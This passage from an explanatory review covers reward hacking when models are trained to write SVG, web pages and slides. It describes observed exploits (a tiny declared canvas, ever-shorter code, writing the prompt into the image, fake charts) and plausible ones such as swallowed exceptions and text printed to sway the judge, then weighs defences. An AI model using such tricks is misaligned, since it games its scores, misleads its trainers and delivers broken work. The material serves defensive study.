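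With the first reward, accuracy on WebGen-Bench rose from 48.8 to 52.2 while the games became visibly worse. A team that tracked only that benchmark would have seen steady progress and missed the reward's fault.

### Loopholes in the renderer and the formula

Some reward hacking exploits the scoring program rather than a judge's taste. Rodriguez and colleagues document three cases in their work on SVG, a format that describes pictures as code.

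The first involved the size of the drawing area. The model had to write code that copied a picture. The scoring program rendered the copy at the size declared in the code, shrank the original to match, and compared the two images pixel by pixel. The model learned to declare a tiny area, such as one unit by one. This removed almost all detail from both images, so they looked alike and the reward was high. The researchers fixed this by always rendering at the original's size.

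The second came from a reward for short code:

length reward = 1 − (max(0, *L* − *R* ÷ 2) ÷ *R*)²

*L* is the length of the model's code and *R* is the length of the reference. If the reference has 1,000 tokens, code of the same length earns 0.75 and code of 500 tokens earns 1, but so does code of 50 tokens. Because the term doesn't discourage code that is far too short, the drawings kept getting shorter until they were useless. One remedy was a fixed penalty for very short code, but training was more stable when the researchers started the length term at a weight of 0.1 and increased it later.

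In the third case, the model drew pictures from written descriptions, and the reward measured how well each picture matched its description. The model exploited this by writing the description into the picture. The researchers removed such text before rendering and added a judge model to the reward. Removing text would not work for websites, because web pages are supposed to contain it.

*CogEvol* reports a similar workaround with slides. The scoring rules for charts applied only to real chart elements, so the model began to imitate charts with styled text. The developers then added a penalty for fake charts.

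### Exploits that are only plausible

Other exploits would work in principle, but none of the training studies above reports them. A model could hide exceptions in empty `catch` blocks to earn WebGen-R1's bonus for error-free runs. It could print praise or instructions on the page to influence the judge, or write a page that breaks just after ReLook's last screenshot. It could also satisfy the interactivity script in *CogEvol* by making every button change colour and do nothing else.

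The known ways to raise lint and speed scores belong in the same group until somebody observes a model learning them from such a reward. They are still worth testing before training starts, and a developer can do this by writing a page for each trick and checking whether it earns a higher reward than an honest page.

### Evidence for the defences

Gates have the most direct support, from the rising render rate in ReLook and the same-data test in *CogEvol*. Neither result isolates the gate's effect, since ReLook also changed its prompts and *CogEvol* added the interactivity measurement at the same time. Gates are also deliberately stricter than human raters. Of the 18 pages that the *CogEvol* gate set to zero in the comparison with human ratings, 13 had received some credit from the human rater, usually for parts that looked right. The developers accept this difference because giving partial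 credit to pages that don't work would encourage the model to write more of them.

Mixing several signals is a common recommendation, but the measured benefit can be small. In the drawing study, training on pixel differences alone reduced the pixel error from 7.48 to 4.77, and mixing all the rewards reduced it to 4.55. This experiment measured ordinary quality rather than resistance to hacking. Wang and colleagues provide a stronger case for mixing, because their second signal corrected a specific fault in the first. Adding signals at random may not help, and the length reward shows that an extra signal can introduce its own loophole.

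**Held-out checks** are tests that play no part in training. ReLook uses one judge model for the reward and another, from a different company, for the evaluation, so a higher score is less likely to reflect only one model's biases. The games in Wang and colleagues' study were a better safeguard than the websites because they tested the quality that training was damaging.

Having people check a sample of pages can reveal faults that no automated signal covers. Li and colleagues had five people compare ReLook's pages with those of the untrained model on 100 tasks, without knowing which model had made which page. The majority preferred ReLook on 50 tasks and the untrained model on 20, with 30 ties. In *CogEvol*, testers found that 6 of 24 pages mixed languages before the repair and 4 of 30 still did afterwards, a fault that the reward did not measure and training had not removed.

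A less aggressive use of a score is to select training examples. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* had a model revise its pages for 1,200 requests, kept the version of each page that a judge model scored highest, and trained the model to write those versions directly. The average score rose from 5.24 to 5.47 out of 10. The model can still learn judge preferences that people don't share, since the judge matched human votes on only 69.5% of pairs. But the training pages are fixed, so people can inspect them beforehand and the model can't find new ways to exploit the score as it trains.

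### The sample page

WebGen-R1's first check would reject the sample to-do list because it is a single file. If the list were rebuilt as a project with the same four faults, it would score well. It would earn the bonus because it logs no errors while loading, and a screenshot would not show that two of its buttons are broken. The judge might deduct something for the pale labels. If another site in the group looked identical but had working buttons, both would earn the same reward, so training would not favour the one that works.

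The interactivity script in *CogEvol* might not help much here. The Delete button appears only after someone types in a task, and the script is poor at filling in text fields. It can click Export, but a working Export saves a file without changing the page, so the broken and repaired versions would look equally unresponsive.

The agent that Wang and colleagues use can type "Buy milk", add the task, click Delete and see that the task is still there, which would lower the page's reward. The agent could still miss the Export fault, which doesn't show in the screenshots.
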